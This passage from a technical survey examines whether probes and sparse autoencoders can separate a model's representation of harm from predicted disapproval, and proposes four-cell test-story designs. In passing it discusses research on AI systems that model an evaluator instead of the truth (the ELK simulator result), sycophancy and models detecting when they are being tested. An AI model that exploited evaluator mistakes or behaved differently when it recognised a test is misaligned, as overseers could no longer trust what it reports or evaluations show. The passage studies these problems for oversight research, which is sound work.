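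The next experiment is closer to the problem of separating harm from predicted disapproval. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The three methods now predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the review's actual sentiment. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain it.

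A third version left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism and labeled the others correctly. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, although a plot showed that the activations were also grouped by Alice's opinion.

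Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may not have tracked a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a feature that registered whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would explain the results equally well. The effect was also weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the researchers had to make Alice repeat herself emphatically to get a similarly clear result.

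Alice's opinion was random, so it disagreed with the review about half the time. The data therefore contained many dissociating cases, but the methods still found the wrong feature because they had no information about which one the researchers wanted. Adding more rules of logic probably wouldn't help with disapproval. A village can't both condemn an act and not condemn it, any more than the act can be both harmful and harmless, so predicted disapproval would pass the same consistency tests as harm. Farquhar and colleagues make this argument about beliefs in general. They say a model would benefit from representing what many political groups and cultures believe when it predicts text from the internet, and those beliefs are consistent too.

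Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy, and combining methods helped only sometimes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that searches for labels that the model can predict from one another did no better than chance when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no way to infer. These methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, and whether that would be harm or disapproval depends on the model and the prompt.

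### What sparsity adds

Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but they assume that only a few features are active on any one input. Without this assumption, an activation that is a sum of features can be split up in endless ways. For example, if harm and disapproval each have a direction, then "harm plus disapproval" and "harm minus disapproval" describe the same activations equally well. Assuming sparsity rules out most alternatives because remixing the features usually makes more of them active at once.

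In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on a set of underlying factors, and work out when the individual factors can be recovered from the activations. If the network has enough dimensions for everything about the factors that affects the labels, the part of the optimal activations used for classification is a linear mixture *Az* of the factors *z*. To recover the factors from this mixture, Zhou and Klindt assume that at most *k* factors are active at once and that the matrix *A* has a "spark" greater than 2*k*. The spark is the smallest number of columns of *A* that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, is zero.

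If two different sets of factors *z* and *z*′ gave the same activations, *A*(*z* − *z*′) would be zero. Each set has at most *k* active factors, so their difference has at most 2*k*, and 2*k* or fewer columns of *A* would be linearly dependent. A spark above 2*k* rules this out, so only one sparse explanation fits. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries built to meet this condition. Zhou and Klindt show that if the network has too few dimensions, its best activations are generally no longer a linear function of the factors. The argument fails in that case.

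The guarantee assumes that the true factors are the sparse ones, but harm and disapproval may not be. Suppose a model represents harm and disapproval along two perpendicular directions of length one. An SAE with one dictionary entry for each direction can reconstruct the model's representation of every text exactly. Both entries are active for the 98 percent of harmful texts that people also condemn, and the weights that the sparsity penalty counts sum to an average of 1.0 per text.

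An SAE with three entries, one for condemned harm, one for harm alone and one for disapproval alone, can also rebuild every text exactly. Only one entry is active at a time, and the average weight is 0.71, so this version scores better on the training formula if the dictionary has room for it. The first entry is active on 98 percent of all harmful texts, and a researcher who looked at the texts that activate it might well name it "harm". The entry for harm alone is active on only 1 percent of texts and would be easy to miss.

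*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if training it twice on the same kind of data gives nearly the same dictionary and the same active features. This is a minimum requirement for finding the true factors, since two runs that find different concepts can't both be right. It doesn't guarantee finding them, because both runs could learn the same "condemned harm" feature. The paper also proves that a stable dictionary isn't enough for identifiability, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct the data just as accurately with different features active.

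It also proves that agreement between runs is nearly guaranteed under four conditions. The SAE must reconstruct the activations accurately. Dictionary entries that are active on the same text, or on any two texts taken together, must be close to perpendicular. The active features must take a wide enough range of values. Finally, no two features can always occur together. Harm and disapproval meet this last condition in the invented example, because each occurs without the other in 1 percent of texts. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't establish how many texts with one but not the other a real SAE would need.

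In practice, SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and matched their features. With the standard design, only about 40 percent of the features active in either run were active in both. The most consistent design, which lets features have negative weights, reached 63 percent. A more elaborate version had near-perfect agreement on artificial data but reached only 37.5 percent on Pythia. A researcher who finds a "harm" feature in one SAE should therefore check whether it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

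### The learner and the examiner

Two parties draw conclusions here, and they face different limits. The learner is the language model in training, which can use only the text it is given. The examiner is the researcher who studies the finished model and can write new texts for it.

Representing harm separately from disapproval helps a language model only on texts where the two differ. If the model already tracks disapproval, also tracking harm removes an average of 0.14 bits of uncertainty per text, which is useful only if the harm affects what comes next. It often would, even when nobody objects. Neighbours who shrug still have to bury their cattle and find water somewhere else, and later sentences may describe this. The average gain per story is small, but a billion stories would include 20 million in which harm and disapproval differ, so a large model could well learn the distinction.

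There is some evidence that networks tend to represent factors separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data showed that there were five. A model could predict the next token by tracking either every joint state of the five processes, which takes 242 dimensions, or each process separately, which takes 10. The trained models used about 11 dimensions, with a nearly separate part for each process.

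Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost information useful for prediction. The models still began by tracking them separately, but with a lot of noise they expanded into more dimensions later in training. This makes it more plausible that a language model would store harm and disapproval separately, although the hidden processes were much less tightly linked than two concepts with a correlation of 0.96. A preference for separate factors also doesn't determine which factors the model separates, and in the invented example these could just as well be harm and oddness.

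In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the Alignment Research Center's problem of the translator and the simulator and proved two results about the limits of training on feedback. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, any AI that does as well as possible under that feedback, whatever the conditions, is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator.

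The second result applies to training methods that are equally likely to produce any of the AIs that perform equally well in training. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these AIs than others, though nobody can currently say whether they make honest ones more likely. A trainer who rewards a model for identifying harm faces the same problem if harm and disapproval coincide in every training case, even if every label is correct.

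Harm and disapproval differ in only 2 percent of ordinary text, but an examiner can write test stories in which they differ more often. On 1,000 new stories, 250 for each cell of the table, the accuracy of the probe that reads only disapproval falls from 98 percent to 50 percent. Theorems about correlated training data don't rule this out, because harm and disapproval are uncorrelated in the new stories. If the model has learned only a blend of the two, testing it on these stories can't create the missing distinction, but it can show that the model lacks it.

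A model might handle rare kinds of story so strangely that we could learn little from the results about how it handles ordinary ones. Träuble and colleagues' work on image models offers mild reassurance. They showed one model combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in its training, and it placed them where one would expect from the pattern of familiar images and reconstructed them accurately. Researchers would have to test whether language models do the same with a story in which villagers are indifferent to dead cattle.

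### Three ways out

The most direct way to separate the concepts is to collect or write dissociating examples. The Alice experiments showed that these examples need labels or some other sign of which concept is wanted. The number of dissociating examples matters more than the size of the whole dataset. With 100 texts of each kind, the estimate of a probe's accuracy on either kind can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and 10,000 more ordinary stories would add only 100 dissociating examples.

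Another approach is to use pairs of examples that differ in only one factor. Träuble and colleagues trained some of their models on such pairs of images, without labeling which factor differed. These models separated the factors much better, often perfectly, even when size and angle were strongly correlated. The pairs also preserved the correlation, because when one of the correlated factors changed, it usually changed only slightly.

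Small changes of this kind are possible only if a factor comes in degrees. If harm is either present or absent, changing it while keeping the disapproval the same always produces one dissociating text, so the pairs can't be made from ordinary stories alone. If harm comes in degrees, a writer can make the cattle slightly sicker and leave the neighbours as angry as before, and both versions remain ordinary stories. Changing only the harm is difficult, though, because readers may expect sicker cattle to make the neighbours angrier even if the text doesn't say so.

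The remaining option is to make assumptions about how the concepts are arranged, such as sparsity. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) make a much weaker assumption than independence, which is that every combination of the factors' values is possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. They trained image models to avoid leaving gaps where a combination should be, and this improved a standard measure of disentanglement by up to 61 percent over earlier methods.

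The invented example satisfies this assumption, since all four cells contain some texts. The assumption rules out the wrong description that uses the sum and the difference of harm and disapproval (each counted as 0 or 1), because only four of the nine combinations of their values ever occur. But it does not rule out describing texts by harm and oddness, because all four combinations of those occur. More than one description may therefore fit the assumption, and Roth and colleagues say that they still rely on the design of the network to settle on the right factors. Finding out how often such methods fail at different strengths of correlation requires experiments in which the true concepts are known.

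None of these approaches would work if two concepts agreed on every possible input, because no text could separate them and no behavior could depend on one rather than the other. A researcher might still find two components inside the model and alter one without the other, but would have no evidence for which to call "harm". The pond stories show that harm and disapproval in general can differ, but harm and one particular judge's disapproval might not. If a judge condemned an act exactly when it left someone worse off, the two would agree on every story, and separating them would take a story with a different judge.

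## How to build test sets in which harm and disapproval vary separately

An examiner needs test stories from all four cells of the table, but no published dataset seems to cover all four for harm and a named judge's disapproval. Researchers have worked out most of the necessary steps for related problems, and those steps can be combined.

### One leak in four versions

Psychologists often write sets of stories that vary two factors independently. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* (Patil and Trémolière, 2021) uses scenarios that each come in four versions, depending on whether the main character expects harm and whether harm follows. In the accidental-harm version of one scenario, Matilda walks past a swimming pool where a child is about to dive into the shallow end. She says nothing because a label has convinced her that it is the deep end, and the child breaks his neck. Each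 scenario gives the background, the danger, the character's belief and the outcome, in that order, so a researcher can change the outcome by rewriting only the end.

Changing the outcome would probably change the disapproval too. Patil and Trémolière describe people who judge accidents as torn between the innocent intention and the victim's suffering, so they would presumably be easier on Matilda if the child had surfaced unhurt. To change the harm alone, the story needs a judge who ignores outcomes. This invented story has one (the words that change are in bold):

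> The owners of a chemical plant judge workers only by whether they follow the manual. The manual says to **shut** the valve at night and **open** it by day. The gas behind the valve blinds people. One night Dana opens the valve, and gas leaks out. It drifts past the **empty quarry** and settles on the **crowded campsite**. The owners read the report on the **leak** and lose the report on the **budget**.

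Swapping "shut" and "open" changes what the owners will think of Dana. Swapping the quarry and the campsite changes who gets hurt.

| | The manual says to shut the valve at night | The manual says to open the valve at night |
|---|---|---|
| **The gas settles on the campsite** | People go blind and the owners condemn Dana | People go blind and the owners praise Dana |
| **The gas settles on the quarry** | Nobody is hurt and the owners condemn Dana | Nobody is hurt and the owners praise Dana |

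All four versions contain the same words in different orders. The story also leaves out the owners' reaction. If it said that they "condemned" Dana, a probe could succeed by detecting that word, even if the model had not predicted their disapproval.

Swapping "leak" and "budget" produces a leak that the owners never discover. Dana has broken the rule and the campers are blind, but the owners don't know of anything to condemn. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) similarly separates what is true from what a character knows. It describes one probe for the beliefs of a story's protagonist, another for those of an all-knowing "oracle", and a third for the four combinations of the two.

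When an act is undiscovered, a probe could detect the mismatch between the owners' beliefs and the world instead of their lack of disapproval. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether any representation, even a photograph, differs from the current state of the world. The lost budget report reduces the risk because the owners are missing exactly one report in both versions.

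### The procedure

Steps that come from published work name it. The other steps, and the combination of all of them, are proposals made here.

1. Name the judge and write down what counts as harm. In the leak story the judge is the owners, and harm means that someone's health, property or livelihood ends up worse. This excludes mere offence and dangers that come to nothing.

2. Write each act as a family of four stories, as the psychologists do. Change the harm through the outcome. Change the disapproval by different means in different families: rewrite the judge's rule in some, replace the judge in others, and change what the judge finds out in the rest. If every condemned act also broke a written rule, a probe for rule-breaking would pass as a probe for disapproval.

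3. Keep the form of the stories equal. Liga and colleagues give the fullest published model for this. The two versions of each of their pairs differ in one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens in every model tested. Moral and non-moral pairs share four sentence templates and end in the same closing words. To choose the non-moral pairs, they repeated a random draw 5,000 times and kept the one that best matched the moral pairs in length and in the size and position of the edit. Their own earlier pairs show why this matters. More than a third of the moral ones had versions of unequal length, and an apparent split between two kinds of internal pathway turned out to depend only on whether the worse version was longer.

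4. Remove cue words. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, asked the people who wrote their stories to avoid morally charged words such as "steal" and "assaulted" when describing actions. Liga and colleagues excluded every word that they counted as an answer, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Swapping words within a story, as in the leak example, goes further, because a classifier that counts single words then can't do better than chance within a family.

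5. Ask people who don't know the intended labels to rate harm and expected disapproval separately. Liga and colleagues' five annotators rated how far each pair involved each of five standards, on separate scales from 0 to 3, without knowing which kind of pair it was or what the study expected. For disapproval, Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, provide a good model: "What proportion of Japanese citizens do you think would condemn Person A?" This names the judge and asks for a forecast instead of the rater's own opinion. For harm, ask who ends up worse off and how. Different people should answer the two questions, so that one answer can't influence the other.

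6. Fix the rule for keeping stories before collecting any ratings. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators chose the intended better version and at least four saw the intended kind of standard, a rule that 227 of 242 pairs passed. No annotator saw any model's output. With families of four, keep or drop all four stories together, and require the harm ratings to stay about the same when only the judge changes, and the disapproval ratings when only the outcome does. Dropping single stories would unbalance the cells, since the harmless acts that people condemn most strongly would probably go first.

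7. Hold out whole templates and topics for testing. Emelin and colleagues sorted the norms behind their stories into 1,000 clusters by meaning and put the most isolated clusters in the test set. If one version of the leak is in the training set and another in the test set, a probe can learn that the campsite is the bad place for gas to settle. For the same reason, uncertainty should be calculated from the number of families, because four versions of one leak are not four independent pieces of evidence.

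8. Check the finished pairs and prompts by hand. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, report that one of their pairing rules joined unrelated texts in about half of the pairs from one part of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. The prompt mattered as well. On correctly paired items, the accuracy of one reward model (a model that scores answers during the training of other models) rose from 39 to 99.6 percent when the prompt included an instruction.

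9. Train a classifier on the words alone and test it on the same held-out stories. A probe that does no better gives no evidence of a concept beyond the wording.

The last step takes little work and can show that a simple classifier does nearly as well as a probe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious requests from harmless ones, with accuracies above 98 percent. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the same data, and usually above 95.

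Probes do somewhat better on better test sets. In XSTest, alarming words occur in both the harmful and the harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the best word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 on it, against 0.88 to 0.93 for probes on four models. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote by a different method, the same probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the word-based classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Most of a probe's apparent ability to detect harm can therefore depend on who wrote the test, which is a good reason to include stories from several writers and hold some writers' stories out of training.

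### What each kind of probe should score

The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, that five idealized, noise-free probes trained to detect harm would give the stories. The last two rows give each probe's AUROC for harm, first on the two cells where harm and disapproval agree, then on the two where they disagree.

| | Pure harm | Pure disapproval | Even blend | Two-to-one blend | Condemned harm only |
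|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, condemned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm, praised or undiscovered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| No harm, condemned | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| No harm, praised or undiscovered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, agreeing cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, disagreeing cells | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five probes are perfect on the agreeing cells, so no result from those cells can tell them apart.

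The two-to-one blend ranks every harmful story above every harmless one, even in the disagreeing cells, although a third of its weight comes from disapproval, much like the regression example in the last section. Neither accuracy nor AUROC would reveal this. Researchers should also report the average score in each cell, and how much the score changes when only harm changes and when only disapproval changes. These changes are 1 and 0 for the pure harm probe, and 0.67 and 0.33 for the two-to-one blend.

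A probe that blends harm and disapproval evenly and a probe that detects only condemned harm both show average score changes of 0.5 for harm and 0.5 for disapproval. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure the effect of adding harm separately in the condemned and the praised stories. Adding harm raises the blended probe's score by 0.5 in both. It raises the condemned-harm probe's score by 1 when the owners condemn the act and by 0 when they praise it.

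Real probes do fail in this way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used the same four-cell layout to separate whether a prompt is a test of the model or a genuine request from whether it looks like a benchmark question or casual writing. These properties are entangled because tests usually look like benchmark questions. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only the cells where the two properties agree, which are benchmark-style tests and casual genuine requests. The probe labelled 98.8 percent of those tests and none of those requests as tests. But it also labelled 94.5 percent of benchmark-style genuine requests as tests, and it missed every casually written test. It had learned the format, which corresponds to the "pure disapproval" column.

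A second probe, trained on all four cells, wrongly labelled only 7.2 percent of the reformatted requests as tests and recognized all the casual tests. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the underlying concept, but it may instead have learned to recognize the single dialogue dataset that all the casual tests came from. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although both are safety benchmarks.

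One harm probe is worth training on just the cells where harm and disapproval agree, and another on all four cells. The first shows what a conventional harm probe picks up. The second, tested on new templates and topics, shows whether the activations contain information about harm that doesn't depend on disapproval.

### Where the stories can come from

Harm and disapproval can vary together in everyday stories, even when people rate them carefully on separate scales. For *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021), 25 people in Tehran rated 150 short scenarios about lying, temptation, compassion and the like. They scored harm to others and violation of social norms separately. In a factor analysis, which uses a few underlying scores to explain why ratings rise and fall together, both ratings depended on the same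 factor. The loadings (roughly, correlations with the factor) were 0.54 for harm and 0.84 for norm violation, compared with 0.80 and 0.95 in an earlier American study with the same scenarios. Natural stories are still useful as a final check, especially stories about accidents and accepted harms such as evictions.

Reweighting keeps the natural stories but counts the rare ones more heavily. In the last section's invented example, giving each of the 200 texts where harm and disapproval disagree a weight of 49 makes the four cells equal and removes the correlation. But by the usual formula for weighted samples, the 10,000 texts then carry only as much information as about 784 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also magnifies labelling errors. If workers got one of the two labels wrong on just 1 percent of the 9,800 ordinary texts, 98 of these would land in the disagreeing cells and make up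 about a third of the texts there. Reweighting is therefore useful as a quick first check, but its reliability depends on how accurately the rare texts are labelled.

Written pairs give the most control. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes manual edits as typically fluent and accurate but relatively expensive, and warns that replacing keywords automatically can create new spurious correlations. Hand-written edits can do this too, if the writers keep making the same kind of change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied pairs in which people had minimally edited a sentence to change whether it followed from another. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55 percent on test items made by adding or removing a negation, compared with 69 percent when trained on unedited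 examples. Training on a greater variety of edits improved accuracy on a different dataset. For the leak story, this suggests using illness, lost money and broken property as harms as well as blindness, and changing the harm in different parts of the sentence.

Language models can write such pairs quickly, but the text they produce can have flaws that affect a probe's results. Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 turn genuine requests into multiple-choice questions, and the model sometimes added an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe mistook 55 to 70 percent of the rewritten requests for tests. Afterwards it mistook about 95 percent, so the answers had hidden much of the effect of the multiple-choice format. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make malicious requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes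 still classified 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests, the probes classified most of them correctly, which is good evidence that the original phrasing was responsible. But "a bread" isn't normal English, and awkward wording may have added to the errors.

A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the stories and people edit and rate them. The drafting model should not be the one under test, because a model that blends harm with disapproval may include hints of blame or only minor injuries in its stories about harm that nobody minds.

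### What Moral Stories makes possible

Emelin and colleagues' Moral Stories is probably the best existing dataset to start from, because it puts the norm, the action and the consequence in separate sentences. Each of its 12,000 stories has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm, the consequence of that action, an action that breaks the norm, and the consequence of that one. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. If he walks her on the leash, she flops down exhausted at home, but if he lets her run free, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

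With this structure, a researcher can read the activations after the action and again after the consequence to see how a harm probe's score changes when the result becomes known. Replacing the norm sentence changes the standard but keeps the events the same. Swapping the two consequences produces stories in which harm and disapproval don't go together. For example, James lets the dog off her leash, nobody gets hurt, and she comes home exhausted.

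The original stories don't separate harm from norm violation. Their writers had to make each consequence reflect whether the action followed the norm. A classifier given only the action correctly classified it as moral or immoral in 79 to 84 percent of cases. Adding the consequence raised this to 98 or 99 percent, because good actions nearly always ended happily and bad ones badly. More recently, Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on these stories without including the norm. The five models they studied most closely scored the version that followed the norm higher in 88 to 95 percent of cases. But the models scored each action together with its consequence, so a model that only rewarded happy endings would also have done well.

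Exchanging the consequences helps only partly. Emelin and colleagues made the same exchange to test whether a classifier could tell plausible consequences from implausible ones. It was right in 87 to 90 percent of cases when it saw only the action and consequence, and in 92 to 95 percent when it also saw the context. Many exchanged stories are therefore recognizably odd, and a probe could learn the oddness. In James's story, the dog can easily come home tired without a leash, but it is harder to see how she could jump on a stranger while wearing one.

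The dataset's consequences also mix harm with disapproval. When Debbie defends her uncle, a police officer caught on camera planting evidence, the consequence is that her friends and community lose respect for her. When a suspect is waterboarded, the action itself is harmful, and the consequence is that he talks. Before using the dataset, researchers would have to sort the consequences into injuries, losses and reactions, and remove the actions that are harmful regardless of their consequences.

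### Objections to constructed stories

Some readers will find Dana's story contrived because few employers care only about the manual. The earlier concern about how models handle rare kinds of story therefore applies here too, and it makes a probe's failures harder to interpret than its successes. If a probe can't separate the cells where harm and disapproval differ, the model may lack the distinction or the stories may be too strange. Strangeness is a poor explanation when the probe does separate them on new topics and without help from the wording. Researchers can also record the probability the model assigns to each story and check whether the result holds among stories with similar probabilities.

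The choice of judge causes a more serious problem. The owners approve when Dana follows the manual and blinds the campers, but most readers would be appalled, at least by the manual. The story therefore separates harm from the owners' disapproval but not from the reader's. If a model represents what an ordinary reader would think, a probe could use that representation and appear to detect only harm.

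In practice, "people in general" means some particular group, so asking about them wouldn't help. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave moral questionnaires to Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowd judgments, including some from Moral Stories. They thought Delphi would reflect the views of young North Americans, and its answers roughly matched what they expected from that group, with the most weight on care and fairness and the least on group loyalty. Forecasts also depend on the group named. Konishi and colleagues asked 687 Japanese adults what share of the country, and what share of their own friends, would condemn an incident they had witnessed. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.72.

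The best reply is to add stories in which the ordinary reader has no objection either. For example, lightning could open the valve, so that the campers go blind but nobody can be condemned for it. Liga and colleagues wrote 58 pairs of roughly this kind, in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. Breaches of etiquette can supply the opposite case, disapproval without harm, because they offend many readers without hurting anyone. Raters should also say what they themselves think of each act. Konishi and colleagues found that telling students how others had judged an act changed the students' forecasts of condemnation considerably and their own outrage slightly, so the two can change together. A later section describes a fuller design that crosses several judges with the standards they apply.

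The new stories may also replace the old confound with another one, such as sentiment. A story in which people go blind is sadder than one in which gas settles on a quarry, and a story with angry owners is less pleasant than one with satisfied owners. A probe for unpleasantness would therefore score highest on stories with both harm and disapproval, lowest on stories with neither, and somewhere in between on the rest. An even blend of harm and disapproval would produce the same pattern, so a researcher who finds it can't conclude that the model has merged the two. The test set also needs harms described in a cheerful tone and unpleasant stories without a victim or a culprit, such as one about an ugly building in the rain. A probe for unpleasantness would give the ugly building a high score, but a blend of harm and disapproval would not.

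No test set can rule out every confound, since any group of stories will differ in ways nobody thought to check. A researcher can still list the likely confounds in advance (sentiment, rule-breaking, missing information, oddness) and include families of stories in which each varies independently of both harm and disapproval. If a probe still tracks harm across all of these families, it is either detecting harm itself or relying on a confound that no one on the project thought of.

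## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

Nobody knows whether a language model stores harm and disapproval separately, so testing a probe on those two concepts can't show how often the probe is wrong. Some researchers have therefore planted concepts in the data. They know which concepts each example contains and how strongly two of them are correlated, so they can measure how well a probe or an SAE recovers each one.

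### Sentences written by a grammar

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, to generate about 383,000 English sentences, each labelled by voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

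They then made science sentences increasingly likely to be positive, using correlation settings of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. At each setting they trained probes and several types of SAE on the activations of two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Only the sentences used to study the models changed between settings, so the experiment tests the effect of the researchers' data rather than of what the models learned.

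Mueller and colleagues scored each method by taking the feature most correlated with each concept in the training sentences. They measured that correlation again on 1,007 new sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, then averaged over the concepts. A perfect method scores 1. The concepts must be uncorrelated in the test sentences because, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) showed in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, the score approaches 1 on correlated data even when every feature is a mixture of concepts. For a similar reason, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares methods only at the same level of correlation.

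Probes scored much higher than any SAE. Their scores were fairly steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then began to fall. When Mueller and colleagues linked the past tense to the passive voice instead, the probes' scores dropped sharply from 0.9. This is expected if a probe gives some weight to whatever else predicts the label. Linear probes could detect each concept almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on the others, so the activations did separate the concepts. The later fall in the scores therefore came from the training sentences, though a researcher who saw only the low scores could easily have attributed the fall to the model.

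The SAEs had a different weakness in that they spread each concept over many features, though most features responded to only one concept. A classifier that used SAE features to detect a concept improved little after the first ten or so. A feature labeled "harm" may therefore represent only part of the concept, and testing it alone could miss harms that other features cover.

### Steering one concept moves the others

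Most features responded to a single concept, so Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering a feature would also change only that concept. They set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest normal value, then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept changed. Their selectivity score was the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in all the others.

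| Average selectivity | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE (keeps only the *k* strongest features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SAE trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to about three and a half times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other labels, such as "past" or "fantasy", so each changes on average roughly 40 to 50 percent as much as the target. Some concepts scored much higher than the average. In Pythia, the best feature from an SAE trained on differences scored 1.29.

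The side effects were about as large when the correlation in the training data was 0.1 as when it was 0.9, so that correlation doesn't explain them. One possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their effect on the final layer, which made the steering stronger and slightly less selective. Steering at five times a feature's highest value is also a very large intervention, and a smaller one might have smaller side effects.

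They also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an *R*² of at least 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. The features didn't interact, yet each one affected several concepts. So if researchers find a harm feature and a disapproval feature that don't interact, they still have to check whether steering the harm feature changes the model's estimate of disapproval, and vice versa.

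### Training on differences between texts

The sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, was the SAE that best withstood correlation. It subtracts one text's activations from another's and describes the difference using as few changes as possible. The paper's example compares a pretty pink round matte frame with an ugly grey round metallic one. Both frames are round, so the shape cancels out, leaving only look, color and texture to explain.

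Mueller and colleagues paired their sentences at random, and this SAE's scores stayed steady until the correlation setting reached 1.0. Joshi and colleagues' theory explains why. It requires that each concept sometimes changes while any given other concept stays the same, however rarely. A high correlation makes pairs that meet this condition rare but doesn't eliminate them. Mueller and colleagues also note that no method can separate two fully correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of exceptions are enough.

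Even the setting of 1.0 may have left some exceptions to the link between domain and sentiment. According to the paper's appendix, only the science sentences became more positive, while the other domains kept an even split between positive, neutral and negative. Even if every science sentence is positive, a third of the news sentences are too, and a pair made from the two differs in domain but not in sentiment. Taken literally, this procedure can't produce an ordinary correlation above about 0.82. Either the appendix's description is incomplete, or the settings of 0.9 and 1.0 stand for weaker links than correlations of those sizes.

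In Joshi and colleagues' own test with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.50 to 0.58 for other SAEs. It did worse than the probe on more natural data, scoring 0.71 on examples of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), compared with 1.00 for the probe.

The theory also assumes that concepts change by continuously varying amounts, but in the earlier example, where harm and disapproval differ in 2 percent of texts, each is either present or absent. In a random pair of texts, both change together 48 percent of the time, and only one changes about 4 percent of the time. Describing harm and disapproval as separate changes takes an average of 1.0 changes per pair. Using one change for "condemned harm" and another for harm alone takes only 0.54. The method would therefore select the second description, which has no entry for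 disapproval.

Texts in which both concepts vary by degree would help, because the ratio of the two changes would then differ between pairs and no single direction would fit every pair. Pairs chosen to differ in only one of the concepts would also help.

### When the dictionary is too small

An SAE can also mix correlated concepts because it has too few entries to give each one its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this by training an SAE with only one entry on artificial activations made from two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions. A was present 25 percent of the time.

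| B is present, when A is present | B is present, when A is absent | What the single entry learned | Does a stronger sparsity penalty fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | A | Nothing to fix |
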